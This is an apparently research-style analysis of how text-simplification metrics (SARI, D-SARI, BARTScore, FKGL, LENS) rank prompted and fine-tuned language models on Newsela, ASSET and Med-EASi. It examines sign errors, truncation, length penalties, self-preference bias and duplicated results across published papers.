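Whoever chose the arrow probably overlooked the minus signs. Without them, Gemma 2 scores 3.90 and GPT-4o scores 2.54, and lower values are better. Reversing the sign of an average log probability is common when training models, where the result is called a loss. But the numbers in the table still have their minus signs, so the arrow is wrong. Its second appearance is not independent evidence, since the two papers share three authors and five identical rows of results.

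Higher BARTScores, meaning those closer to zero, are better. Among the eight systems in Qiang and colleagues' table, Llama 3.1 therefore ranks first at −2.28, ahead of GPT-4o, and Gemma 2 ranks last. Following the arrow in Fang and colleagues' table would reverse the correct order, putting the original Llama 2 first at −3.85 and the open model Mixtral last at −2.33.

Neither paper gives the direction or the checkpoint in its main text. Both describe BARTScore as a measure of preserved meaning and fluency, which suggests source to output, but their scores, between −2.28 and −3.90, look more like comparisons with a reference. With the default checkpoint, He and colleagues' human summaries scored −1.38 from source to output and between −2.7 and −3.3 when compared with references, and simplified articles usually stay closer to the source than summaries do. This is a weak clue, because the texts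 and their lengths differ and another checkpoint would shift the scale.

### Copying, repetition and missing endings

He and colleagues tested BARTScore by damaging good texts and checking whether their scores fell. In one test, they replaced each human summary with a copy of the whole article. These are the scores from the news-summary version:

| Direction | Human summary | Copy of the article |
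|---|---|---|
| Source to output | −1.38 | −0.37 |
| Reference to output | −2.72 | −3.02 |
| Output to reference | −3.25 | −2.83 |
| Average of the last two | −2.98 | −2.93 |

Copying the source raised the score in every direction except from reference to output, where the copy included details that the reference had left out. The largest gain was from source to output, because BART can easily predict each next word of a copy when given the source. The typical probability per token in that direction rose from 25% to 69%.

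A length check catches copying in a summary, but a simplification can be as long as its source, so length alone may not reveal a copy or a near-copy. *Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023) reports the source-to-output score but warns that it isn't a direct estimate of quality and roughly measures how conservative a system is. This reading is sensible, because a very low score may indicate invented content, while a score close to zero may only mean that the system changed little. The best source-to-output score for a simplification is therefore not zero, and a researcher can judge a system's score better by comparing it with the scores of an unchanged copy and a human rewrite.

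Repetition can raise the score too. He et al. added copies of each summary's last four tokens to its end. The average score for the output given the reference rose from −2.72 to −2.12 with ten copies and to −1.45 with 30. The score for the output given the source fell slightly with ten copies, from −1.38 to −1.49, but rose to −1.09 with 30. The score for the reference given the output barely changed.

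This happens because, after a few repetitions, BART gives the next one a high probability, which raises the average. If "It delayed the decision" were followed by four more tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its score would rise from −1.15 to −0.63. Current language models rarely repeat themselves like this, so the weakness matters mostly for older and smaller systems.

He and colleagues tested a more realistic fault by cutting off the end of summaries. The source-to-output and reference-to-output scores didn't fall reliably as more text was removed. The output-to-reference score detected these cuts well, but its paraphrase version failed to penalize summaries whose sentences were in the wrong order. Because each direction misses some faults, He and colleagues recommend reporting the output-to-reference score together with the others.

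He et al. found that some scores based on probability rate random strings of common phrases too highly. The scores for translation and summarization don't, apparently because such strings have so little to do with the source or reference. They also note that passing their tests doesn't make a score good. BLEU passed all of them for translation, yet it agrees less well with human judgments than scores that failed some.

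### Long documents

By default, *bart_score.py* cuts both texts after 1,024 tokens without warning. The limit isn't easy to raise, because BART has a separate learned representation for each position in a text and none beyond that point.

The 200 Newsela articles that Fang and colleagues used average 1,103 words. English text usually has about 1.3 tokens per word, so an average article would have over 1,400 tokens, and the program would discard more than a quarter of it. When BARTScore measures how probable the output is given the source, this penalizes a system for simplifying the whole article. Suppose the output's tokens have an average log probability of −1.5 when they concern the part of the article that BART received and −4 when they concern the missing part. An output that covers the article evenly would score about −2.2, while one that stopped at the cut would score −1.5.

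Truncation matters less when scoring from output to reference, because simplified articles are usually shorter, but articles at Newsela's harder levels are still long enough to be cut off. Scoring an article in sections would avoid the problem if someone first matched the sections of the two texts, but the average of the section scores would be a different measure from the score for the whole article.

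LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score* uses the same checkpoint but has a default limit of 256 tokens, or about 200 words. A researcher who kept this default when comparing two news articles would score little more than their opening paragraphs.

### Preference for related models

A score based on one model's probabilities may favour text that the same model wrote. To test this, He and colleagues trained two sizes of BART and two of T5, another sequence-to-sequence model, to summarize news articles. Each model then scored the summaries of all four, from source to output:

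| Summaries by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Every model gave its own summaries the highest score. They can't all be right, so quality alone can't explain the pattern. It arises partly because each model searched for a summary to which it assigned a high probability, which is also what the score measures. The bias towards models of the same family but a different size is weaker. BART-large scored BART-base's summaries clearly above those of both T5 models, but T5-small scored them slightly above T5-base's. When the paraphrase version scored from reference to output, the four sets of summaries were within 0.09 points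 of one another.

*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) tested BARTScore and two similar scores on summaries and concluded that the higher scores this bias produces don't necessarily mean better text. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the same bias in newer language models used as judges, and attributes it to treating probable text as good text. It suggests combining several judges and leaving out any related to the system being tested.

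Some of the evidence of self-preference in judges is now in doubt. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference came from the judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. Correcting for this uncertainty left half of the reported effects statistically insignificant. The percentage doesn't carry over to BARTScore, because the judges in these studies choose between two answers, while BARTScore assigns each text a number.

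In simplification, BARTScore's bias toward related models would matter most when one of the systems is based on BART. Fang and colleagues' comparison includes one, BART-SWIPE, which other researchers had trained on pairs of Wikipedia articles. Its score of −3.16 is worse than those of most of the other systems, so any advantage was too small to help it much. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 aren't based on BART, so this bias can't explain the differences among their scores. One of them could still benefit if its wording happened to be closer to what BART predicts.

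## Six prompted models on news articles: D-SARI against the other scores

Fang and colleagues asked six language models to simplify the same news articles and computed all four scores. Mixtral ranks first on SARI, BARTScore and FKGL but third on D-SARI, where Mistral 7B ranks first and GPT-4 last. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show how much D-SARI's penalties can change a ranking.

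### The test and its results

The test set was 200 articles drawn at random from Newsela, averaging 1,103 words each. Four of the models are open: Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B from Meta, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral AI. ("7B" means seven billion parameters.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are commercial models from OpenAI. None of the six had extra training on simplification for this comparison.

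Every model received the same three prompts, and the published scores are averages over them. The first prompt asked for familiar words and shorter clauses suited to school pupils. The second stated that simplifying is not summarizing and asked for a parallel version of the whole text. The third gave a complete example of an article and its simplification, told the model not to shorten the text drastically, and required subheadings.

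Fang and colleagues also averaged over Newsela's four reading levels, using each editor's version in turn as the reference. Each SARI score below therefore summarizes 2,400 comparisons (200 articles, three prompts and four references). The ranks in brackets count lower grades and BARTScores closer to zero as better, although the paper's arrow for BARTScore points the other way.

| Model | SARI | D-SARI | BARTScore | FKGL |
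|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.29 (1) | 24.50 (3) | −2.33 (1) | 7.21 (1) |
| Mistral 7B | 33.73 (2) | 26.76 (1) | −3.67 (5) | 9.26 (5) |
| GPT-4 | 33.61 (3) | 22.67 (6) | −2.78 (4) | 7.58 (3) |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.45 (4) | 23.24 (4) | −2.49 (3) | 7.28 (2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.51 (5) | 24.92 (2) | −3.85 (6) | 9.77 (6) |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.38 (6) | 22.71 (5) | −2.45 (2) | 7.81 (4) |

Some of these ranks depend on tiny differences. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.04 points on D-SARI, and the second- to fourth-place models on SARI are within 0.28 points of one another. The paper gives no margins of error, so these positions could easily change with another 200 articles. By contrast, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 differ by 4 points on D-SARI.

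### How far the rankings agree

With six models and no ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 − (sum of *d*²) / 35, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The D-SARI and BARTScore ranks differ by 2 for Mixtral, 4 for Mistral 7B, 2 for GPT-4, 1 for Llama 3, 4 for Llama 2 and 3 for GPT-3.5. The squares of these differences add up to 50, so the correlation is 1 − 50/35 = −0.43. The middle column below shows the correlation for every pair of scores, calculated the same way.

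| Scores compared | All six models | Without Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SARI and D-SARI | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| SARI and BARTScore | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SARI and FKGL | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| D-SARI and BARTScore | −0.43 | 0.80 |
| D-SARI and FKGL | −0.43 | 0.80 |
| BARTScore and FKGL | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Six models are too few to establish how two scores are related in general. Random rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.43 about 42% of the time, and one at least as far as 0.83 about 6% of the time. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 are only 0.28 points apart on SARI, but if they swapped places, the correlation between SARI and D-SARI would fall from 0.31 to −0.03.

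The negative correlations come entirely from Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, which take the top two places on D-SARI and the bottom two on BARTScore and FKGL. Among the other four models, D-SARI agrees fairly well with both scores, as the last column shows.

### The penalties decide the order

If Fang and colleagues computed SARI and D-SARI with the same program, the difference between the two scores is what each model lost to D-SARI's penalties:

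| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.79 |
| GPT-4 | 10.94 |

The losses vary by 4.0 points, while the SARI scores vary by 2.9. The D-SARI ranking therefore depends more on the penalties than on the quality of the edits, at least as SARI measures it. If GPT-4 had lost only as much as Mistral 7B, its D-SARI would have been 26.64, almost level with first place.

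SARI and D-SARI rank models much more alike when D-SARI's penalties are similar for every model. *Simplify-Pro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, on texts of more than 1,000 tokens, with example simplifications in the prompts. On medical texts, the penalties lowered each model's score by between 6.7 and 7.1 points, and the correlation between the SARI and D-SARI rankings works out at 0.85. On Wikipedia articles, they lowered scores by between 7.9 and 9.1 points, and the correlation is 0.82.

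### ChatGPT's short outputs

The large losses in the six-model comparison most likely occurred because several of the models wrote too little. In *Progressive Document-level Text Simplification via Large Language Models*, Fang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) measured the length of ChatGPT's output, using a version of GPT-3.5 and nearly the same three prompts. They took 500 Newsela pairs with articles of under 1,000 tokens and 500 with longer articles. The table gives average lengths in tokens and lists three of the editors' four versions from hardest to easiest.

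| | Shorter articles | Longer articles |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 818 | 1,506 |
| Editors' versions | 833, 805, 768 | 1,286, 995, 863 |
| ChatGPT, basic prompt | 352 | 445 |
| ChatGPT, warned not to summarize | 334 | 329 |
| ChatGPT, given an example | 308 | 378 |

On the shorter articles, the editors kept nearly the full length, while ChatGPT kept less than half. Its outputs were even shorter when the prompt warned against summarizing. The longer articles had 84% more tokens than the shorter ones, but ChatGPT's outputs grew by only 26% with the basic prompt and not at all with the warning.

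These figures are good evidence about GPT-3.5. The lengths of the other five models' outputs are unknown, so applying the same explanation to GPT-4 is an inference.

### How much of GPT-4's loss length can explain

Suppose GPT-4 wrote 352 tokens where the reference had 833, as ChatGPT did on the shorter articles. The penalty for short outputs would be

LP1 = exp((352 − 833) / 352) = 0.26

This removes about three quarters of the addition score but doesn't affect the other two parts. GPT-4's loss of 10.94 points is an average over the three parts, so they lost 32.8 points in total. Neither paper reports the parts separately, but other studies indicate how much of that total could have come from the addition score.

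Addition scores are usually low. Sun and colleagues tested four systems on D-Wikipedia, and the highest addition score was 16.80, for a model trained on that collection. Scores are even lower on single sentences. *EditNTS* (2019), which describes a system trained to predict individual edits, reports 1.84 for addition and 85.36 for deletion on Newsela. In nine results for Llama in *OasisSimp* (2026), a study of English and Asian languages, addition scores range from 0.25 to 3.15.

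LP1 would have lowered GPT-4's D-SARI by 4.2 points if the model's addition score was as high as 16.80, and by 0.7 points if that score was 3. For an output this short, the remaining 6.8 to 10.2 of the 10.94 points would have to come from SLP, the sentence-count penalty on the score for keeping.

SLP would indeed be severe for such an output. For the shorter articles, the editors' versions average 770 tokens and 43.8 sentences, or 17.6 tokens per sentence. At that rate, 352 tokens make 20 sentences, and SLP = exp(−23.8 / 43.8) = 0.58. Suppose that GPT-4's SARI of 33.61 consisted of 6 for addition, 40 for keeping and 54.8 for deletion:

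| Part | SARI | Penalty | D-SARI | Points lost from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 6.0 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Keep | 40.0 | 0.58 | 23.2 | 5.6 |
| Delete | 54.8 | None | 54.8 | 0 |
| Average | 33.6 | | 26.5 | 7.1 |

The calculated loss is 7.1 points, mostly from the number of sentences, but GPT-4 lost 10.9. Even the strongest possible sentence penalty, 0.37, would raise the calculated loss only to 9.9. Short outputs can plausibly account for most of GPT-4's loss. The rest may have arisen because its score for keeping was higher than in this example, or because some of its outputs were too long for the reference and incurred the other length penalty.

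### Evidence for and against the length explanation

The scores in the *Progressive* paper provide a better check because the length of the outputs is known. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT scored 34.23 on SARI and 23.43 on D-SARI for the shorter articles. This drop of 10.8 points is almost the same as GPT-4's. The paper's own method, ProgDS, has ChatGPT group the paragraphs by topic, simplify them one at a time and then replace difficult expressions. Its outputs were closer in length to the editors' versions, and its D-SARI was only 5.8 points below its SARI (38.53 against 44.35).

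On the longer articles, ChatGPT's shorter output lost fewer points, although a shorter output should normally lose more. ChatGPT lost 9.6 points with the basic prompt, when it wrote 445 tokens, but only 5.5 with the warning, when it wrote 329. One possible reason is that a very short text keeps so little of the source that SLP has less to reduce. Very low BLEU scores suggest that three of Sun and colleagues' systems also wrote far too little on Newsela, and each of the three lost less than 4 points.

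AgentSimp, the system that Fang and colleagues built for their study, is a second complication. It gives copies of one model different roles, such as simplifying a paragraph or explaining technical terms, and then has the model join the results. Working paragraph by paragraph should prevent the model from summarizing the whole article. The version of AgentSimp with the highest D-SARI, which uses GPT-4, scored 41.58 on SARI and 30.72 on D-SARI, compared with 33.61 and 22.67 for GPT-4 with a single prompt. But the penalties still took 10.86 points off its SARI score, nearly as many as the 10.94 they took off GPT-4's score with a single prompt.

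AgentSimp may have made the opposite mistake and written too much. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* reconstructed the system from its published prompts, because the code isn't public, and compared its edits with those of Newsela's editors. Deletions made up 48% of the editors' edits but only 19% of AgentSimp's, while elaborations made up 17% of the editors' and 34% of AgentSimp's. A text with few deletions and many elaborations is likely to be longer than its reference, which D-SARI penalizes heavily. Outputs can therefore lose the same number of points for being too long as for being too short.

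The four reading levels also cause some of the loss, because one output can't match four different lengths. When the *Progressive* paper scored the professional editors' own versions as outputs, those versions lost 17.8 points on the shorter articles (65.82 to 48.05), more than any of the six models lost in the other study. The average lengths show how this can happen. One of the editors' versions averages 833 tokens, only 28 more than another, which averages 805. If the first is the output, the second is the reference and the 818-token article is the source, the penalty for long outputs is exp(−28 / 13) = 0.12, which removes 88% of the scores for keeping and deletion.

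### Why the two 7B models did well on D-SARI

If length explains the ranking, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B should have written longer outputs than the other four models, or at least outputs with more sentences. Their FKGL grades are the highest, at 9.26 and 9.77, while the other four are between 7.21 and 7.81. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B may therefore have left more of each article unchanged. A lightly edited article stays near the length of the editors' versions, especially at the harder levels, so D-SARI penalizes it less than a summary of half that length.

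Length might also explain the two models' poor BARTScores. If Fang and colleagues scored outputs given the source, the standard program's limit of 1,024 tokens would have favoured short versions of an article's opening over simplifications of the whole article. The same difference in length would then raise a model's D-SARI and lower its BARTScore. But we don't know whether they scored in this direction, and invented or garbled content would also lower BARTScore.

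Results for other small models make this account less certain. On 200 Newsela articles, *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* found that deletions made up 72% of the edits by Qwen 2.5 7B and 68% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 55% for GPT-5. Both small models are newer than Mistral 7B and Llama 2, and a share of edits doesn't measure length, but the result is a reason not to assume that small models generally write longer simplifications. Publishing the average number of tokens and sentences for each of the six models would settle the question.

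### Fine-tuning the two small models

Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Newsela, continuing the models' training on at most 500 examples of the task. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | SARI | D-SARI | BARTScore | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 32.51 | 24.92 | −3.85 | 9.77 |
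| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 36.51 | 26.92 | −3.13 | 6.77 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 33.73 | 26.76 | −3.67 | 9.26 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 37.20 | 27.98 | −2.84 | 5.29 |

Both models improved on all four scores. They lead the other four models on SARI, D-SARI and FKGL, but still trail them on BARTScore. The test favours them somewhat, because their training examples came from the same editors who wrote the references. The paper also doesn't say whether the training examples excluded the 200 test articles. If they included some of those articles, the improvement would be partly due to memorisation.

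Models can be ranked on FKGL by the lowest grade or by the grade closest to the editors' versions. In the *Progressive* paper, those versions average 6.61 for the shorter articles and 6.87 for the longer ones. All six prompted models are above this range, so their order is the same either way. The order of the fine-tuned models depends on which aim is used. Mistral 7B has the lowest grade at 5.29, but Llama 2 7B, at 6.77, is much closer to the editors' versions.

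D-SARI rose by only 2.0 points for Llama 2, about half its gain on SARI, and by 1.2 for Mistral 7B, about a third of its gain, because the penalties increased. This is surprising, since fine-tuning can correct excessive deletion. In *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, training on 1,700 Newsela pairs reduced the share of deletions to 46% for both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two points below the editors' share. But both models were trained and tested at a single middle reading level. A model that learns to write at the right length for one level will still lose points when D-SARI compares its output with texts at the other three levels.

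Replacing the two prompted 7B models with their fine-tuned versions also changes the correlations between scores across the six models. The correlation goes from −0.43 to 0.94 for D-SARI and FKGL, and from 0.83 to −0.54 for BARTScore and FKGL. It rises from 0.31 to 0.83 for SARI and D-SARI, and stays at −0.43 for D-SARI and BARTScore. The articles, the scoring methods and four of the six models are the same in both cases, so the correlations reflect this selection of models more than any lasting relationship between the scores.

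### Identical results for different test sets

The six-model study also includes three older systems for comparison. Keep it Simple learned to simplify without paired examples, BART-SWIPE is a BART model trained on Wikipedia pages, and the third plans an operation for each sentence before rewriting it. The *Progressive* paper reports results for all three on its set of shorter articles:

| System | Test set | SARI | D-SARI | BARTScore | FKGL |
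|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it Simple | 200 articles | 33.26 | 26.58 | −2.92 | 9.32 |
| Keep it Simple | 500 shorter pairs | 33.26 | 26.58 | −2.92 | 9.32 |
| BART-SWIPE | 200 articles | 30.23 | 23.78 | −3.16 | 8.58 |
| BART-SWIPE | 500 shorter pairs | 30.23 | 23.78 | −3.16 | 8.58 |
| Plan-guided | 200 articles | 36.52 | 27.31 | −3.18 | 7.85 |
| Plan-guided | 500 shorter pairs | 43.33 | 36.62 | −3.03 | 6.74 |

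Both papers report the same eight numbers for the first two systems. The test sets can't be the same, because the 200 articles average 1,103 words and every article in the other set has fewer than 1,000 tokens. Independent tests would almost never agree to two decimal places on all eight numbers, so at least one paper probably copied results from a different set of articles.

Keep it Simple, an older system published in 2021, appears to beat GPT-4 on D-SARI by 3.9 points, but its score may come from shorter articles. Such an effect could be large, since the plan-guided system's D-SARI differs by 9.3 points between the two papers, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the six prompted models.

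The *Progressive* paper has a similar problem within its own results. A test that removes individual steps of ProgDS is labeled as using 300 of the shorter articles, but its scores for the complete method exactly match those reported elsewhere for the longer ones, so one of the labels must be wrong. The evidence from ProgDS about length still holds, because the method lost fewer points than ChatGPT with a basic prompt on both sets.

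Some of the same rows appear a third time in Qiang and colleagues' comparison of newer models. Qiang and colleagues credit the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores to the six-model study, and their rows for the three older systems are also identical to that study's. But they say they drew 200 Newsela articles at random for their own experiments. If this was a new sample, the older and newer models in their table simplified different articles, and a gap of a point or two between them may come from the articles rather than the models.

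## GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2: different winners on articles and on sentences

In early 2025, Qiang and colleagues tested three newer models on whole news articles and on single sentences. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 70B is an open model from Meta, and Gemma 2 2B is a small open model from Google. GPT-4o has the highest SARI of the three on every test set, but Llama often does best on the other scores. GPT-4o has the lowest FKGL grade of the three on articles but the highest on sentences.

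### Three models on news articles

Qiang and colleagues drew 200 articles from Newsela and, to simplify them, used the second of Fang and colleagues' three prompts, which warns against summarizing. The table also includes the plan-guided system's scores, which they reprinted from Fang and colleagues. BARTScores closer to zero are better, although the paper's arrow points the other way. The fourth column gives the share of each system's SARI that D-SARI's penalties removed, assuming that the same program computed both scores.

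| System | SARI | D-SARI | Share lost | BARTScore | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.96 | 29.60 | 29% | −2.54 | 5.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.70 | 25.78 | 30% | −2.28 | 8.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.55 | 22.16 | 25% | −3.90 | 10.24 |
| Plan-guided | 36.52 | 27.31 | 25% | −3.18 | 7.85 |

GPT-4o beats Llama on SARI, D-SARI and FKGL. Its 5.3-point SARI lead is larger than the 2.9-point spread among Fang and colleagues' six prompted models. D-SARI's penalties reduce GPT-4o's and Llama's SARI scores by nearly the same proportion, so this time they don't change the order.

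The FKGL result depends on treating the lowest grade as the best. In the *Progressive* paper, the editors' versions of longer Newsela articles average grade 6.87. GPT-4o is 1.41 grades below that and Llama is 1.43 above it, so they are about equally far from the editors' level. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different articles, but it shows that GPT-4o's score, almost three grades lower than Llama's, isn't clearly better.

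Gemma is last on all four scores, even when the comparison includes the five older systems in the paper's table. It trails Llama by 7.2 points on SARI, 3.6 on D-SARI, 1.62 on BARTScore and nearly two grades on FKGL. When two models differ this much, any of the four scores is enough to identify the weaker one. Gemma's last place is least clear on D-SARI, where it is only half a point behind GPT-4. Like Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B in Fang and colleagues' study, Gemma has a high FKGL grade, a poor BARTScore and fairly light D-SARI penalties, but its SARI is so low that it still comes last on D-SARI.

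GPT-4o scored 8.4 SARI points higher than GPT-4, but the gap is hard to interpret because GPT-4's score is an average over three prompts, while GPT-4o's comes from one. The two scores may also come from different articles.

### Does heavier rewriting lower BARTScore?

Llama's BARTScore is 0.26 higher than GPT-4o's. Because the score is an average logarithm, the difference converts to a ratio of probabilities:

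exp(−2.28) / exp(−2.54) = exp(0.26) ≈ 1.30

BART's geometric mean probability per token was 10.2% for Llama and 7.9% for GPT-4o, a ratio of about 1.3. These probabilities are for the models' outputs if BART was scoring those, or for the editors' versions if BART was predicting them from the outputs. The ratio between Llama and Gemma is much larger, about five.

One explanation is that GPT-4o rewrote the articles more thoroughly, since BARTScore tends to be higher for repeated wording than for new words. GPT-4o's FKGL grade is 2.8 below Llama's, which is consistent with more thorough rewriting.

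Across the eight systems in the table by Qiang and colleagues, those with lower FKGL grades tend to have better BARTScores. The Spearman correlation between low grades and good BARTScores is 0.55, and still 0.32 without Gemma. If rewriting were the main influence on BARTScore, systems with lower grades should tend to score worse. However, eight systems are too few to establish a trend, and FKGL is a crude measure of rewriting. Gemma's low BARTScore could also come from errors unrelated to how much it rewrote.

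BARTScore's limit of 1,024 tokens could also lower GPT-4o's score for covering more of each article than Llama did. Another possible cause is that GPT-4o left out or changed more facts.

To confirm the rewriting explanation, a researcher would need the length of each output, the share of its wording that comes from the source, and the direction and checkpoint of the BARTScore calculation. The most direct test would compare articles simplified by the same model. If the articles GPT-4o changed most also have its lowest BARTScores, and human checkers find them no less accurate than the rest, rewriting is probably the cause.

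### Llama 3.1 against an older planning system

Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2023) introduced the plan-guided system in *Document-Level Planning for Text Simplification*. Its planning model labels each sentence as one to copy, rephrase, split or delete, taking the surrounding sentences into account. A second model then rewrites the text.

Llama 3.1 scores better than this plan-guided system on SARI, by only 0.18 points, and on BARTScore, by 0.90, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability per token. The plan-guided system does better on D-SARI, by 1.5 points, and on FKGL, by 0.45 grades. Which system appears to win therefore depends on which scores a researcher reports.

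The D-SARI result plausibly comes from how each system shortens an article. The plan-guided system can drop content only by deleting a sentence or shortening it while rephrasing, whereas a prompted model writes the whole article at once and can easily compress it. The plan-guided system should therefore stay closer to the references in length and number of sentences, and the penalties did remove less of its score (25%) than of Llama's (30%).

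The plan-guided system has the second-worst BARTScore of the eight, even though it copies some sentences word for word, which should raise its score if BART scores outputs given the source. This is another hint that the published values compare outputs with references, though errors in the rephrased sentences could also explain the low score.

The article samples may differ, so neither the SARI gap nor the D-SARI gap means much. In a separate study of scientific texts, *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track*, Papandreou, Bakker and Kamps (2025) report that a plan-guided BART model had the highest SARI on sentences and that Llama 3.1 was competitive without training in the field.

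### The same models on single sentences

Qiang and colleagues tested the same three models on the 359 test sentences of ASSET and on 300 short medical texts from Med-EASi. The prompt included the instructions given to ASSET's human editors, plus three examples. The paper reports LENS for these tests instead of D-SARI and BARTScore.

| | ASSET: SARI | ASSET: FKGL | ASSET: LENS | Med-EASi: SARI | Med-EASi: FKGL | Med-EASi: LENS |
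|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 45.27 | 6.53 | 65.58 | 100 | 9.59 | 65.89 |
| GPT-4o | 49.20 | 7.20 | 72.28 | 40.81 | 7.73 | 65.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.27 | 5.62 | 74.64 | 39.55 | 6.86 | 69.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.20 | 6.53 | 72.44 | 38.91 | 7.67 | 66.57 |

On both test sets, SARI ranks GPT-4o first, Llama second and Gemma third. FKGL and LENS both rank Llama first, Gemma second and GPT-4o third, although Gemma and GPT-4o are nearly tied in three of those four rankings. Llama's lead on LENS is larger, at over two points on each set.

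The FKGL winner would change again if the best score were the one closest to the human references' grade. Gemma would win on ASSET, where its 6.53 matches the references, and GPT-4o would win on Med-EASi by 0.06 grades. Llama would come last on both.

GPT-4o seems to have edited the ASSET sentences more lightly than Llama did. *MUSS* reports an FKGL of 10.02 for the unchanged sentences, so GPT-4o lowered the grade by 2.8 and Llama by 4.4. GPT-4o also had a higher BERTScore, 86.38 against Llama's 79.80. In Kew and colleagues' study of 44 models, BERTScore rose with the similarity between a system's output and its source, so a high value often means the system changed little.

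On articles, GPT-4o's output had a lower grade level than Llama's, so GPT-4o isn't simply the more cautious model. The prompts may explain the reversal. The article prompt gave no examples, while the sentence prompt gave three example pairs, and many ASSET editors changed only part of a sentence. GPT-4o may have imitated these partial edits more closely than Llama did. Running both models on both tasks with and without examples would test this.

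Gemma comes much closer to GPT-4o on sentences than on articles. It trails by three SARI points on ASSET and two on Med-EASi, but by 12 on the Newsela articles. A ranking of small models on single sentences is therefore a poor guide to how well they simplify documents.

Qiang and colleagues copied several of the 2023 models' rows in the same tables from Kew and colleagues, and made mistakes on Med-EASi. They give OpenAI's Davinci-002 an FKGL of 43.67, which is its BERTScore; the original FKGL is 10.05. They also give Davinci-003 a LENS of 46.80, where the original table has 60.71, which makes Llama 3.1 appear 22 points better than Davinci-003 on LENS when the difference is 8.

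The ASSET table also leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 47.69 on SARI in the 2023 study with the same instructions. That would have ranked it second, ahead of Llama 3.1. But its LENS score was 69.17, below all three newer models. From GPT-3.5-Turbo to Llama 3.1, SARI scores on ASSET barely changed, while LENS scores rose by more than five points.

### How a model can outscore the human references

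All three models score higher on ASSET than the human references, whose SARI is 45.27. Kew and colleagues calculated the human score by picking one of the ten references for each sentence at random and scoring it against the other nine. It measures how closely one editor agrees with the rest, so a model can exceed it.

A system can agree with the editors more than they agree with one another. Suppose seven of ten editors kept a certain word of the source. SARI's credit for keeping the word is then 0.7, and a system that always follows the majority earns it. The editors themselves can't all earn that much. One who kept the word agrees with six of the other nine and earns 6/9, or 0.67. One who deleted it agrees with two of the other nine and earns 0.22. The average editor earns

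0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.53

The full formulas are more complicated, but the advantage of following the majority remains.

Additions work similarly, because language models tend to choose common words, which are more likely than an unusual synonym to appear in at least one reference. The model's output is also scored against ten references, while each human version is scored against only nine.

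GPT-4o's 49.20 therefore means that its edits matched the editors' typical choices better than one editor's edits usually do. Its simplifications could have been better or just more conventional. In a small human evaluation, GPT-4o's sentences did better than the references overall but not on simplicity.

Systems outscored human references before large language models became common. On TurkCorpus, the older test set whose editors only reworded sentences, *MUSS* reports 40.04 for the human references. Two systems that are small by current standards scored higher. ACCESS, which lets users set the length and difficulty of the output, scored 41.38, and the MUSS system scored 42.62.

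The human score also varies slightly with the method. *MUSS* reports 44.87 when averaging over all ten ASSET references instead of picking one at random, while *An Unsupervised Method for Building Sentence Simplification Corpora in Multiple Languages* (2021) reports 45.14. A model that beats the human references by less than half a point may therefore do so only because of which human score it is compared with.

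### Why human scores are not a common ceiling

The human rows in these tables look like upper limits, but each collection produces them differently:

| Collection | References per text | What the human version is compared with | Human SARI | Best language model in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 10 | The other nine | 45.27 | 47.69 |
| Newsela | 4 | The other three | 60.11 | 40.27 |
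| Med-EASi | 1 | Itself | 100 | 40.14 |

Med-EASi has only one human version of each text, so that version is scored against itself and gets 100. A second medical writer who simplified the same texts independently would score far below 100, and perhaps no higher than GPT-4o's 40.81, though checking this would require a second set of references. GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't mean that it reached 41% of human quality.

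On Newsela, the human score is almost 20 points above the best model's. Kew and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can't match professional editors. Part of the gap probably comes from the references. The four references for each article were meant to form a graded series, so a sentence in one version can reappear in the next with little or no change, whereas ASSET's ten editors worked separately. Two Newsela versions can therefore resemble each other closely without being better simplifications than ASSET's.

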